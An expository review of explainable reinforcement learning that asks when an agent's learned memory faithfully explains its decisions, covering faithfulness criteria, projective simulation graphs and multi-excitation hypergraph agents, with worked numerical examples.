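# Explaining an agent's decisions by its learned memory: graphs, hypergraphs and training histories

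## What it takes for a memory to explain a decision

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial-intelligence research that tries to explain why a program that learned by trial and error behaves as it does. In several of its methods, a person reads the program's memory to learn why it acted. That memory may be a network of linked concepts, a table of past successes, a training log or a file of notes in plain English. Whether this works depends on how the memory is related to the action, which varies considerably between systems.

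LeMaitre, Krumm and Briegel (2024), in *Multi-Excitation Projective Simulation with a Many-Body Physics-Inspired Inductive Bias*, built a simulated computer technician. A customer brings in a machine with disappearing files and visible marks on its parts. From these symptoms, the program hypothesizes physical and software damage to the motherboard and the solid-state drive, then decides to replace the components. It gives the customer this sequence of steps as its explanation.

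A competent human technician might give much the same account. But the route would look the same if the program had chosen the fix some other way and constructed the route afterwards. Whether the route is the true reason for the choice depends on how the program works, which nobody can establish by studying the route alone.

### Agents, rewards and graphs

The technician is a reinforcement-learning agent. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run, which sometimes means accepting a poor reward now for a better one later. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A policy can be deterministic, written π(s) = a, where state s always leads to action a,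 or stochastic, where π(a|s) is the probability of each action a in state s. A trajectory is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one run.

Many agents also estimate future reward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In the simplest form of Q-learning, a standard training method, the agent's whole memory is a table of these values, which it updates after every step. The table contains no intermediate steps, so a reader can learn little more from it than that the chosen action had the highest value. For harder problems, a neural network replaces the table, and the reader can no longer look up the entry.

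A graph gives a memory more structure by joining nodes with edges. In a directed graph, each edge runs one way, such as from a symptom to a suspected cause. In a weighted graph, each edge has a number. When an agent uses a graph as its memory, the nodes typically stand for things it can observe, consider or do, and the weight of an edge governs how likely the agent is to follow it.

An ordinary edge joins one node to one other, which makes it awkward for representing a technician's diagnosis that rests on two symptoms at once. A hyperedge joins one set of nodes to another, so it can connect "files disappearing" and "visible marks" together to a hypothesis that itself has several parts. A graph with such edges is a hypergraph. Formally, each hyperedge of a directed hypergraph with node set V is a pair (V_in, V_out) of non-empty subsets of V. An ordinary directed graph is the special case in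 which both subsets have a single member.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithful explanations, which describe what actually produced a decision, from plausible ones, which people find convincing whether or not they are faithful. Researchers often confuse the two. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes that explanation for the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

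Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argued that asking people to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the computation would already understand the program and would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the right answers more often and score better, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Similarly, a customer's satisfaction with the technician's diagnosis is evidence only that the diagnosis is plausible.

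To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change something and observe the result. In erasure, one of the tests Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed, the tester deletes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and expects the decision to change, or deletes the lowest-ranked parts and expects it to stay the same. The counterpart for a memory is an intervention, in which the tester deliberately changes the memory to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against judging an explanation as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the program loses information, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. It is more useful to know how faithful the explanation is for a given task or range of inputs. For example, a memory might explain an agent's routine decisions well but its unusual ones badly.

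### Built in, or added afterwards

One response to this difficulty is to avoid separate explanations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticized the common practice of training a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one and calling the imitation an explanation. The imitation is imperfect, since otherwise it could replace the original, so it must be wrong in some cases. A user who knows that it agrees with the original 90% of the time does not know in which 10% of cases it is wrong.

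Rudin's more serious criticism is that an imitation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe its computation. Most programs that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, not race. Because both correlate with race in the data, an imitation could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A defendant would then hear a reason the program did not use. Rudin prefers models restricted to a readable form that "provide their own explanations".

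The example matters for any memory built by watching an agent, because such a memory could predict the agent's every move and still give the wrong reason for it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests in the field rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They did not endorse this assumption, and the example counts against it.

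Readability is a matter of degree, though. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which adds information after the fact and may not reveal how the model works. He divided transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, such as whether one can prove that training will converge to a single solution. No type of model has these properties automatically. Lipton pointed out that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

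Anyone can follow one of the simulated technician's routes in a few seconds, for example, but its whole memory is too large to hold in mind. The smallest memory that its makers judged sufficient for all its training cases has more than 110,000 adjustable weights. A single route, however, leaves out the competing edges, whose lower weights are part of the reason the agent did not go somewhere else.

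LeMaitre and colleagues nevertheless class their agent as intrinsically interpretable, meaning designed from the start so that people can understand its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that labels of this kind are claims that need to be verified by the same tests as any other explanation. Their cautionary example is attention, the set of numbers with which many neural networks weight the parts of their input. Researchers had treated attention as a built-in explanation before several studies in 2019 cast doubt on its faithfulness.

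Evidence from networks that take graphs as input supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) examined designs that classify a graph and also output the part of it meant to justify the answer. Training implicitly pushes popular designs of this type towards the smallest part that is enough to produce the answer. That part works well as an explanation when the right answer depends on whether a certain pattern is present. In general it is not faithful, because a faithful explanation must contain everything that caused the answer and nothing else. These networks classify graphs rather than act, but even though they were designed to explain themselves, separate analysis was needed to find out when they did.

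*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a more recent, testable definition. It counts a model as inherently interpretable only if the variables named in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output, and only if the explanation predicts what will happen when someone alters them. The prediction must be made before the test. If the explanation implies that the model's score for an output will change by Δ̂, and the tester observes a change of Δ, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a stated tolerance ξ. The alterations must also be of a kind that training has prepared the model for, because an odd reaction to an outlandish change might reveal little about ordinary decisions. Finally, each concept in the explanation must have an assigned meaning.

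### Three questions to ask of a memory

A memory can fail to explain a decision in several largely unrelated ways, so it helps to consider each one separately.

*Does the agent compute its action from this memory?* The technician does so by construction, because a walk through the hypergraph selects the fix. The walk drops the symptoms once it reaches a hypothesis, so they can influence the fix only through the hypothesis.

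Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set out the same requirement for robots and self-driving cars that write down their reasoning before they act. They call the reasoning mechanistically faithful if the scene can affect the action only through it. Replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the text should then make the car turn right, because the camera image has no other path by which to restore the original plan. They showed that a mechanistically faithful policy must produce text consistent with both the scene and the action, but that consistent text does not guarantee faithfulness, since a policy can write coherent reasons and compute the action without using them. They also compared two versions of a driving model on 200 samples and found that further training often improved the planned path where the written reasoning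 had stayed the same or become worse. This is weaker evidence than an intervention would give, but it is what one would expect if part of the text had no effect on the action.

An action-selecting memory is one from which the agent computes its action. A parallel record is a memory that someone keeps alongside the policy, or builds by observing it, and that the agent does not use to choose. The technician cannot act if its hypergraph is deleted, whereas deleting a parallel record does not change what an agent does. A parallel record can still be accurate and useful for predicting the agent's actions, but it takes further argument to show that it is the reason for them.

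A memory can explain a decision correctly only if its nodes have the right labels. The technician agent handles integers, such as 17 for the motherboard, 20 for physical damage and 11 for the instruction to replace components. The words are there for the human reader. The reward ties node 20 to physical damage, because the researchers wrote an answer key for each case, rewarded the agent for matching it, and added their own rules about which fixes suit which causes. If somebody swapped the words for "physical damage" and "malware" on the customer's screen, the agent would behave exactly as before and still compute every fix from its memory, but its explanations would be false. Wrong labels are easy to detect in a simulation with an answer key, but much harder to detect when an agent forms its own intermediate nodes and somebody names them later.

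An edge is strong because of what happened in training, so a person who asks why the agent favours new parts may be asking about its training. Even a complete training log can fail to show which runs produced the memory. If a hundred runs rewarded the same step, removing any one of them might change nothing, and it would be misleading to call that run the cause. Some of the memory also didn't come from training. The researchers fixed the order of the technician's steps, from symptom to hypothesis to fix, before the first run, and only the weights came from experience.

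The word "self-explanation" can be confusing because it covers two practices. An agent may expose the part of its memory that it used, or it may give an account in words. The technician speaks to its customer in words, but each phrase is a fixed translation of a node, so its explanations are of the first kind. Lipton described a system of the second kind, by Krening and colleagues. One model learned to choose actions, and a separate model learned from human players' explanations to turn the first model's internal state into sentences. Training rewarded sentences for resembling what people say, which tends to make them plausible but doesn't establish that they are faithful. Lipton added that people may have the same problem, since they may also decide by one process and explain by another.

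The same problem arises with language models that write out their reasoning step by step. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses this text as an explanation in a critical domain should supply measurements and validation tests with it. According to the paper, using a model with readable computations instead does not guarantee faithful reasoning, but it lets an investigator find a spurious step and trace its source.

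### Memory among the kinds of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they try to explain. It counts 176 works on the policy as a whole, 90 on a single action, and only 13 on a particular sequence of events. Memory has no category of its own, and the methods that rely on it are spread across the others.

Of the survey's 54 works in which the agent learns a readable policy directly, five give the policy the form of a graph, and the technician's family of agents is not among those five. Another 34 works fit a readable substitute to an opaque policy, and nine of these substitutes are graphs. Both kinds of graph can have nodes, arrows and probabilities, but a graph that the agent follows is an action-selecting memory, while a graph fitted to its behaviour is a parallel record. The survey also includes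 a method that stores each state's chance of leading to success (filed under the expected outcomes of an action), methods that identify the states with the greatest effect on training (under policy summaries), and visual tools that help experts debug an agent.

Saulières also found that, of the 238 papers directly within the field, 55 compared their explanations with those of another method and 55 included a user study. Saulières would like more of both. More user studies would show which explanations people can use but, if Jacovi and Goldberg are right, not which ones are faithful. Testing whether a memory faithfully explains a decision requires an intervention.

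## Projective simulation: deciding by a walk through a memory graph

The simulated technician belongs to a family of learning agents called projective simulation (PS), which began with physicists in Innsbruck, Austria. In a reflex, a stimulus directly triggers a response, so an agent that has only reflexes cannot recall an experience without acting on it. To overcome this limit, *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2013) proposed a memory in which the agent can replay past experiences, and variations on them, without moving. The replay continues until it reaches an action, which the agent then takes.

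The memory is made of clips, which are short fragments of experience. A clip may hold a percept (something the agent has observed), an action, or a short sequence of both. *Projective simulation for classical learning agents* (Mautner, Makmal and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of seeing a red ball, kicking a ball, and seeing a red ball and kicking it. Weighted edges connect the clips into a directed graph called the episodic and compositional memory (ECM).

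### The walk from percept to action

An observation activates the matching percept clip. The activity then hops along an edge to another clip, and keeps hopping until it arrives at an action clip, which triggers the real action. In standard PS only one clip is active at any moment, whereas the technician's version allows several. Each edge from clip i to clip j has a weight, its h-value, and the probability of a hop is that edge's share of the total weight leaving clip i:

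p(j|i) = h(i, j) / Σₖ h(i, k)

Every h-value starts at 1, so an untrained agent chooses evenly among its options.

Melnikov, Makmal and colleagues (2015), in *Projective simulation with generalization*, describe an alternative called softmax:

p(j|i) = exp(β h(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(β h(i, k))

The larger β is, the more often the walk takes the strongest edge. Under the share rule only the ratios between competing h-values matter, and under softmax only the differences. To tell how strongly the agent prefers an option, a reader therefore needs to know the h-values of the competing edges and which rule is used, as well as the option's own h-value.

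In the simplest ECM, percept clips connect directly to action clips. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) classifies this form as tabular. Every walk is a single hop, so the memory explains a decision no better than a Q-learning table does. A more informative explanation needs clips between the percepts and the actions.

### Learning by reward, forgetting and glow

After each action the agent receives a reward λ, which may be zero, and updates its h-values. For the edges that the walk used, the rule is

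h ← h − γ(h − 1) + λ

All other edges follow the same rule without the λ. The forgetting parameter γ, between 0 and 1, pulls every h-value back towards its starting value of 1.

Mautner and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which an attacker shows an arrow and the agent must move left or right to block it. Suppose that γ is 0.1, the left arrow appears three times in a row, and the agent moves left and earns a reward of 1 each time. The h-value of the edge from the left arrow to "move left" goes from 1 to 2, then to 2 − 0.1 + 1 = 2.9, then to 2.9 − 0.19 + 1 = 3.71. The edge to "move right" stays at 1 because it earns no reward and forgetting only reduces the part of an h-value above 1. The probability of moving left rises from 0.50 to 0.67, then 0.74, then 3.71/4.71, or about 0.79. Under softmax with β = 1, the final h-values would give about 0.94.

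If the rewards continued without interruption, the h-value would level off at 11, where forgetting cancels each new reward, and the probability at about 0.92. This agent will still make occasional wrong moves however well it has learned, so a wrong move alone doesn't show that it has learned a wrong association. If the rewards stopped after the third, ten further steps would bring the h-value down to about 1.95, slightly less than that of an edge that has just been rewarded once. The weight combines how often an edge was rewarded with how recently, and nobody can separate the two afterwards, so tracing a decision to particular experiences requires other methods.

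Some rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them, so each edge has a second number, its glow, which is set to 1 when the walk uses the edge and shrinks by a factor of 1 − η at every step without use. A reward λ then strengthens each edge by λ times its glow. With η = 0.2, an edge last used two steps before a reward of 1 gains 0.64. Glow measures only how recently an edge was used, so an edge can grow strong because it was in use shortly before successes to which it contributed nothing. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* adds that in tasks made up of separate episodes, the glow has to go back to zero at the start of each one, or rewards in one episode would strengthen edges used in the previous one.

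### How new clips arise

The graph can also grow. In Briegel and De las Cuevas's design, a new percept adds a clip, and the agent can compose further clips from those it already has, which lets it simulate situations it has never met. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) points out that even a random sequence of existing clips may form an episode the agent never experienced. A walk can therefore produce an action without being a recollection, so "it remembered that..." may be the wrong explanation.

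Melnikov and colleagues used clip creation to make PS agents generalize. In one task, the attacker's arrow comes in an unlimited number of colours, and only its direction matters. An agent with the two-layer memory would meet a new percept every time and could only guess. Their agent also creates wildcard clips, which leave out part of the percept, such as "left arrow, any colour" or "red, any direction". Rewards from left arrows of many colours accumulate on the edge from "left arrow, any colour" to the correct move, so the agent does much better than chance. But the agent must receive direction and colour as separate pieces of information, and the rule for building a wildcard clip fixes what it stands for.

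### Which route was the reason?

There is a strong case for treating this memory as an explanation, because the graph itself computes the action. Nobody has to build a second model that imitates the agent, so Rudin's objection to such imitations does not apply. In *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables*, Eva, Ried and colleagues (2022) contrast the ECM with neural networks, which spread information over many units that usually have no clear meaning on their own. In an ECM, a single clip can hold everything relevant to the decision at that moment.

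The next hop depends only on the current clip, not on how the walk got there. The probability of a route is therefore the product of the probabilities of its hops, and adding up the routes gives the policy. Fankhauser, Fiderer and Briegel (2026), in *Interpreting Quantum Learning Models via Stochastic Processes*, write the policy of standard PS in this form, as a sum over all paths from the percept to the action. One can also use the sum to answer what-if questions exactly, such as what the agent would do if an edge were weaker, by changing that edge's value and adding up the routes again.

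This still leaves more than one candidate for "the reason". For example, suppose a percept leads to clip 1 with probability 0.6 and to clip 2 with probability 0.4, and each clip leads to either action a or action b.

| Route | Chance of reaching the clip | Chance of a from there | Contribution to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through clip 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Through clip 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Both | | | 0.66 |

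Suppose the agent has just done a, and the log shows that the walk went through clip 1. The log correctly records the walk, but it doesn't explain why the agent did a rather than b, because the two actions were equally likely at clip 1. Deleting the edge to clip 1 would send every walk through clip 2 and raise the probability of a from 0.66 to 0.90. Deleting the edge to clip 2 would lower that probability from 0.66 to 0.50. Going through clip 1 therefore made a less likely, and the agent did a despite it.

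Someone investigating one incident needs the walk. Someone asking why the agent usually takes action a in this situation needs the sum, in which clip 2 contributes more, and someone trying to change the behaviour needs the recalculation with an edge altered. All three explanations are faithful, but they point to different clips. A system that displays the single walk can therefore mislead a user who takes it as an answer to one of the other questions. The full sum is also much harder to take in than one walk. It has two terms here, but infinitely many in a graph with loops.

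Some versions of PS weaken the link between the walk and the choice. Mautner and colleagues describe a mechanism called reflection, in which each percept–action edge has a tag that records whether it earned a reward the last time it was used. If the walk reaches an action by an edge with a bad tag, the agent discards that walk and starts again, up to a set number of attempts. With two equally weighted actions, a and b, and one repeat allowed, a bad tag on b raises the probability of a from 0.50 to 0.75 without changing any h-value. A log of only the final walk would omit the discarded ones. *Quantum-enhanced deliberation of learning agents using trapped ions* (2014) describes a variant that keeps walking until the process reaches its stationary distribution. The chance of being at any clip then no longer depends on where the walk began, and the particular path has no bearing on the choice.

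In quantum versions of PS, the sum over routes generally fails. Fankhauser and colleagues give the example of a system that oscillates between two states, with the time step chosen so that one step gives even odds of finding it in either state. Adding up the routes predicts even odds after two steps as well, but the routes interfere, so the system is certain to be in the state it didn't start in. Fankhauser and colleagues show that one can still describe such dynamics as steps between clips, but either some transition weights become negative and the clips are no longer states that the process definitely occupies, or each step also depends on earlier steps. In the second case, an explanation of one hop has to include the relevant part of the history before it.

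### What researchers have read from trained memories

The clips in these examples had known meanings or none. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019), the preprint of the article by Eva and colleagues, tests whether blank clips can acquire a meaning that an outsider can recover. The agent receives an object that it knows only as a number from 1 to 27, and predicts the outcome of an experiment on it. Three properties that the agent never observes, called mass, charge and size, determine all the outcomes. Each property has three values and governs two of the six experiments. Mass, for instance, determines both the reading on a spring scale and what happens when something strikes the object. Of the 18 possible predictions, six are right for any given object, so a guess succeeds one time in three.

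The ECM has 27 object clips, nine blank intermediate clips and 18 prediction clips, with every clip in one layer connected to every clip in the next. The agent in effect gives the object one of nine labels and bases its prediction on the label. A "boredom" rule rejects predictions about experiments it has already mastered for that object, so that the agent tries the others. After five million rounds, the agents were right at least 90% of the time.

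Ried and colleagues then read the weights in two ways. First, they looked for groups of intermediate clips that represent the values of one property. Every object should connect strongly to exactly one clip in such a group, just as an object has only one mass, and they scored every possible group on this criterion. Second, they worked backwards from the predictions to find experiments whose outcomes depend on the same clips. In one agent, the second method assigned clips 2, 6 and 7 to one pair of experiments, clips 0, 1 and 5 to another, and clips 3, 4 and 8 to the last. The first method found two of these sets but missed the one with clips 0, 1 and 5.

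Over 20 agents, the backward method found 3.00 ± 0.32 hidden properties, against a true number of three. It found only 2.73 ± 0.29 values per property instead of three, and 7.65 ± 0.57 distinct clips were in use instead of nine. Someone reading these memories would usually get the number of properties right but would sometimes miss one of their values.

The intermediate clips also helped the agents. Ried and colleagues withheld all feedback on one combination of object and experiment, then tested the agents on it. Agents without the middle layer stayed at chance, while those with it succeeded 69 ± 25% of the time. This would be expected if a label learned from one mass experiment carries over to the other, though the wide spread suggests that some agents benefited much less. Agents with the middle layer also needed far more training. Two-layer agents reached about 90% on the ordinary task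 within 10,000 rounds, a five-hundredth of the training used for agents with the middle layer. The researchers had set the number of blank clips to nine, exactly the number of values to be found. Their preliminary tests suggested that extra clips slow learning slightly, but too few are a serious obstacle.

Research on animal behaviour has used PS differently, to find out what strategy an agent learns and why it works. *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned* (Muñoz-Gil, López-Incera and colleagues, 2023) simulates a forager that searches a plane for scattered targets. The forager perceives only a counter, which gives the number of steps since it last turned or found a target. It can either continue straight or turn in a random direction. It receives a reward of 1 for each target it finds, then resumes at a fixed distance from that target, called the cutoff length. Its learned strategy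 consists of one turning probability for each value of the counter.

The researchers trained ten agents for each cutoff length. In all but one environment, the best of the ten found targets more efficiently than the strongest strategies in the earlier literature. The learned probability of turning peaked unexpectedly when the counter equalled the cutoff length, and the peak was larger for shorter cutoffs. In Muñoz-Gil and colleagues' explanation, a forager that walks straight for the cutoff length may come back close to the target it has just left and narrowly miss it, and turning at that moment gives it another chance to reach the target.

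The peak was visible in the agent's memory, but explaining it took a separate calculation about distances and angles, since the agent stores nothing about where targets are. For counter values far above 100, the turning probability was still at its initial setting of 0.01 because the agents had too rarely walked that far to change it. A reader could mistake this value for a learned preference for long straight walks. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues expect other learning algorithms to give similar results, so the insight came more from the simple percept and small table than from anything specific to PS.

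### A memory that predicts

The agents described so far strengthen an edge when it leads to reward. The agent in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2025) strengthens an edge when it leads to a correct prediction. Its design follows active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses the model's predictions to choose what to do.

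In FEPS the ECM is this world model. Each observation has several "clone" clips, so that two places that look alike can have separate clips, and each action has its own set of edges. The agent hops from its current clip to the one it expects next, then compares that clip's observation with what it observes. As long as the predictions are right, the edges involved build up a count called confidence. The first wrong prediction ends the run, and each edge receives reinforcement in proportion to its count. A strong edge thus records that an expectation has held up, which helps explain what the agent expects but not yet why it acts as it does.

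A second graph, the policy, links each clip to the available actions. The agent computes the weights of these links from the world model instead of learning them from reward. Each weight is an expected free energy, G. For each action, G is the expected mismatch between the outcome and the agent's preferences, minus the uncertainty about which clip comes next. The probability of an action is a softmax of ζG, where ζ is an adjustable number.

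Pazem and colleagues claim that FEPS is interpretable in three ways: users can read the world model, they can trace a decision as a walk on a graph, and learning consists of strengthening associations. The claim about learning holds for the world model. Whether users can read the world model depends on its size, because the number of edges is the number of actions times the square of the number of clone clips. With two actions and 12 clone clips (three for each of four observations), the model already has 288 edges.

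Tracing the path to a decision only partly explains it. The last hop, from a clip to an action, follows a weight that summarizes a calculation over possible next states, so a user who wants the reason has to unpack that calculation. The user also needs to know the sign of ζ, which is not in the graph. ζ is usually negative, so a high G counts against an action. While the agent explores, Pazem and colleagues make ζ positive so that a high G counts in an action's favour, because the agent would otherwise stay where it can already predict everything.

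Pazem and colleagues tested the agents on a timed-response task and on navigation in a grid where different places can look the same. The agents learned to tell the ambiguous situations apart and could work out the best policy for any target observation. These results support using the world model as a basis for action. The case for interpretability rests on the design, though the researchers did use the readable structure to devise methods for pursuing long-term goals and correcting mistaken beliefs about the current state. They also mention that in some other PS agents a neural network updates the h-values, for example to handle continuous percepts. Such agents still decide by a walk through the graph, but the reason for any particular weight is as hard to find as in other neural networks.

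### Who supplies the meaning of a clip

According to Fankhauser and colleagues, clips get their meaning from how they were formed and what they do in the memory. Percept and action clips stand for whatever the agent's sensors and actuators connect them to. Intermediate clips are typically remembered percepts or actions, or combinations of these. This account of meaning works well for wildcard clips, whose content follows from a rule.

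Even a percept clip has only the meaning its designers gave it. In *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents*, López-Incera, Ried and colleagues (2020) trained groups of agents to reach food they could not see, and tightly aligned swarms formed when the food was far away. They chose PS partly because it let them study what the agents learn and why. Each agent had 25 percept clips, each combining a description of the neighbours ahead, such as "three or more, mostly moving away", with a similar description of those behind. These labels are correct because the researchers wrote the code that assigns them. But the clips do not distinguish three neighbours ahead from thirty, so an explanation based on this memory cannot do so either.

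The blank clips in the experiment by Ried and colleagues are harder to interpret. The learned weights show that certain clips belong together and that they predict the scale and the collision. People supply the name "mass", as the researchers acknowledge, and any property that produced the same pattern of outcomes would fit the weights equally well. The names also don't transfer between agents, because each trained agent assigns the nine values to its nine clips in a different order. Ried and colleagues suggest that a program could turn the walks into sentences such as "I predicted that the scale reading would be high because object 2 is heavy". Some clip on the walk did lead to the prediction, but the word "heavy" is only as reliable as the analysis that attached it to that clip. In their tests, that analysis recovered fewer than eight of the nine values on average.

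Designers fix part of a clone clip's meaning in FEPS, and the agent learns the rest. Each clone clip is tied to an observation, so a user knows that a given clip means, say, a wall to the left. The agent's learning determines which of several such walls the clip represents, and the user has to infer this from the clips that lead to it and away from it.

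## Hypergraph memory: explaining decisions that combine several concepts

In standard projective simulation, the next hop depends only on the one active clip, so a decision based on several facts needs a clip that contains all of them. LeMaitre and colleagues give the example of an agent deciding whether to eat out, whose active clip might be "hungry, at least $100 to spend, no time to cook, good restaurant nearby". The walk can hop from there to "go to the restaurant", but the hop doesn't show which of the four facts mattered. An agent that would have gone even without the money could make the same hop as one that would have stayed at home without it.

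The number of combined clips also grows quickly. Four yes-or-no facts have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024. Each combination needs its own clip and edges, and what the agent learns about one does not carry over to the others.

### Several excitations at once

Multi-excitation projective simulation (MEPS) gives each fact its own clip, called an atomic clip, and allows several clips to be active together. In the restaurant example, eight atomic clips ("hungry", "full", "at least $100", "less than $100" and so on) are enough to represent all 16 combinations. Each active clip carries an excitation, which one can picture as a particle on the clip, and the set of clips active at a given moment is the excitation configuration. Each directed hyperedge leads from one configuration to another and has an h-value.

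An observation excites a set of percept clips. The agent then draws the next configuration using the h-values of all hyperedges that start from the current one, by the share rule or softmax as in standard PS. It repeats this step until it reaches a configuration that its designers have assigned to an action. After the reward, it updates the hyperedges by the usual PS rule, with glow and forgetting.

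In this general form, MEPS is standard PS in a different notation, since the agent would behave the same way if each configuration were drawn as a single node of an ordinary graph. LeMaitre and colleagues therefore use the unrestricted version as their standard PS baseline. The hypergraph makes it easier to see which facts a configuration contains, but each combination still has its own weights, so a hop doesn't show which facts mattered. It can show this only if the hyperedges leave some facts out.

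### The few-body restriction

Restricting the hyperedges also makes learning more practical by reducing the number of weights. With |V| atomic clips there are 2^|V| − 1 non-empty configurations, and a hyperedge can join any configuration to any other, so an unrestricted agent has (2^|V| − 1)² weights to learn. That is 65,025 weights for the eight clips of the restaurant example and about 1.1 trillion for 20 clips. With 20 clips, the agent also samples from more than a million options at every step.

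LeMaitre and colleagues took their solution from physics, where complicated behaviour among many particles usually arises from interactions between a few at a time. They allow only a few excitations to take part in each hyperedge, while the others stay where they are. The designer lists the permitted pairs (i, o), where i is the number of excitations that go in and o the number that come out. The number of weights then grows at most in proportion to

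I · O · |V|^m

where I is the largest permitted i, O the largest permitted o, and m the largest permitted sum i + o. The growth is polynomial instead of exponential. With at most two excitations in and two out, 20 clips need fewer than 44,000 weights.

Polynomial growth can still be steep. LeMaitre and colleagues suggest that an m of about 10 should be enough for many problems, because people can combine only a handful of facts in one thought. But with up to five excitations in and five out, 20 clips would need about 470 million weights. Designers also have to use what they know about the task to rule out most of the remaining hyperedges.

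One way to do this is to arrange the clips in layers and allow excitations to move only to the next layer. Suppose the first layer has clips 1 to 4, the second has clips 1′ to 4′, and clips 1, 2 and 3 are active. At each step, one excitation may move to one clip, or two excitations may move to two clips. The agent can therefore choose from 3 × 4 = 12 single moves and 3 × 6 = 18 double moves, 30 in all. If it samples the hyperedge from {1, 2} to {2′, 3′}, it removes the excitations from clips 1 and 2 and puts excitations on 2′ and 3′. Clip 3 stays active, so the new configuration is {3, 2′, 3′}.

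A log of this step shows that the agent used clips 1 and 2, and that clip 3 was active but took no part. A walk through combined clips could not show this. Clip 3 still made the step less likely by offering alternatives. If all the weights are equal, the chosen hyperedge had a probability of 1/30. With clip 3 inactive, there would have been only 14 options, and the probability would have been 1/14. One can find this effect only by recalculating the probabilities without clip 3. The log also can't show whether clip 1 mattered more than clip 2, because the weight belongs to the pair. LeMaitre and colleagues assume that the clips in a hyperedge are equally important, and suggest separate weights for clips as a possible extension.

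The designer must also decide what happens to an excitation that stays behind, like the one on clip 3. This choice affects how long a walk, and therefore an explanation, can be. The limits below come from applying the proofs by LeMaitre and colleagues to a memory with five layers of ten clips.

| Rule for excitations left behind | Upper limit on the length of a walk |
|---|---|
| They stay and may move at any later step | 14,641 steps |
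| Those in the earliest layer must move first | 40 steps |
| The agent discards them | 4 steps |

Walks become very long under the most permissive rule when one excitation can turn into many, each of which must then move separately. LeMaitre and colleagues regard such walks as pathological, since an agent that marks almost every concept as relevant explains very little. Discarding gives the shortest explanations, but the agent forgets any fact it doesn't use immediately, even one that would have been useful two steps later.

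### A game with a distraction

LeMaitre and colleagues first tested the restriction on a variant of the game in which a defender must block an attacker. The attacker shows three digits from 0 to 9 and then goes to one of two doors. Whether the sum of the first two digits is even or odd determines the door. The third digit is a distraction. The defender gets a reward of 1 for the right door and −10 for the wrong one.

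The researchers compared agents whose hyperedges start from exactly one, two or three digits and end at a door. They trained 50 agents of each type for 10,000 rounds.

| Agent | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-body | 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 | Never learns the task |
| Two-body | 3 × 100 × 2 = 600 | Learns it perfectly, and fastest |
| Three-body (standard PS) | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | Learns it perfectly, but more slowly |

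The one-body agent can do no better than guessing, because any single digit leaves both doors equally likely. The two-body agent learns faster than the three-body agent because it has fewer combinations to learn. In 10,000 rounds, each pair of values for the first two digits comes up about 100 times, but each combination of all three comes up only about ten times. An ordinary Q-learning table did slightly better than the three-body agent but worse than the two-body agent.

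The game was a test of learning, but it also provides the paper's best evidence that a restricted hypergraph can improve an explanation. In each round, the two-body agent chooses among six hyperedges, each connecting one of three pairs of digits to one of two doors. A hyperedge that includes the third digit is right only half the time, so an agent that is nearly always right must be using the hyperedges that start from the first two digits. Its log therefore shows the two digits that matter and omits the third. The trained three-body agent is just as accurate and its log is also faithful, but the log is much less informative because each hyperedge includes all three digits. A reader would have to compare the ten hyperedges that differ only in the third digit to discover that it is irrelevant.

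This advantage depends on choosing the right number of excitations, which was easy here because the researchers designed the game so that two was right. With a limit of one, the log would still be faithful, since a single digit would have selected the door, but the agent would only be guessing. The comparison also omits the wildcard clips of Melnikov and colleagues, which let a PS agent with single excitations ignore part of a percept.

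In a second version of the game, the Deceptive Invasion Game, the attacker announces one of ten doors, then goes either there or to the next door along, depending on whether the sum of two observed values is even or odd. The one-, two- and three-body agents have 240, 1,800 and 4,000 weights, and they rank in the same order as in the first version. The defender learns which combinations earn a reward without having any concept of deception, though an observer would say that the attacker sometimes lies.

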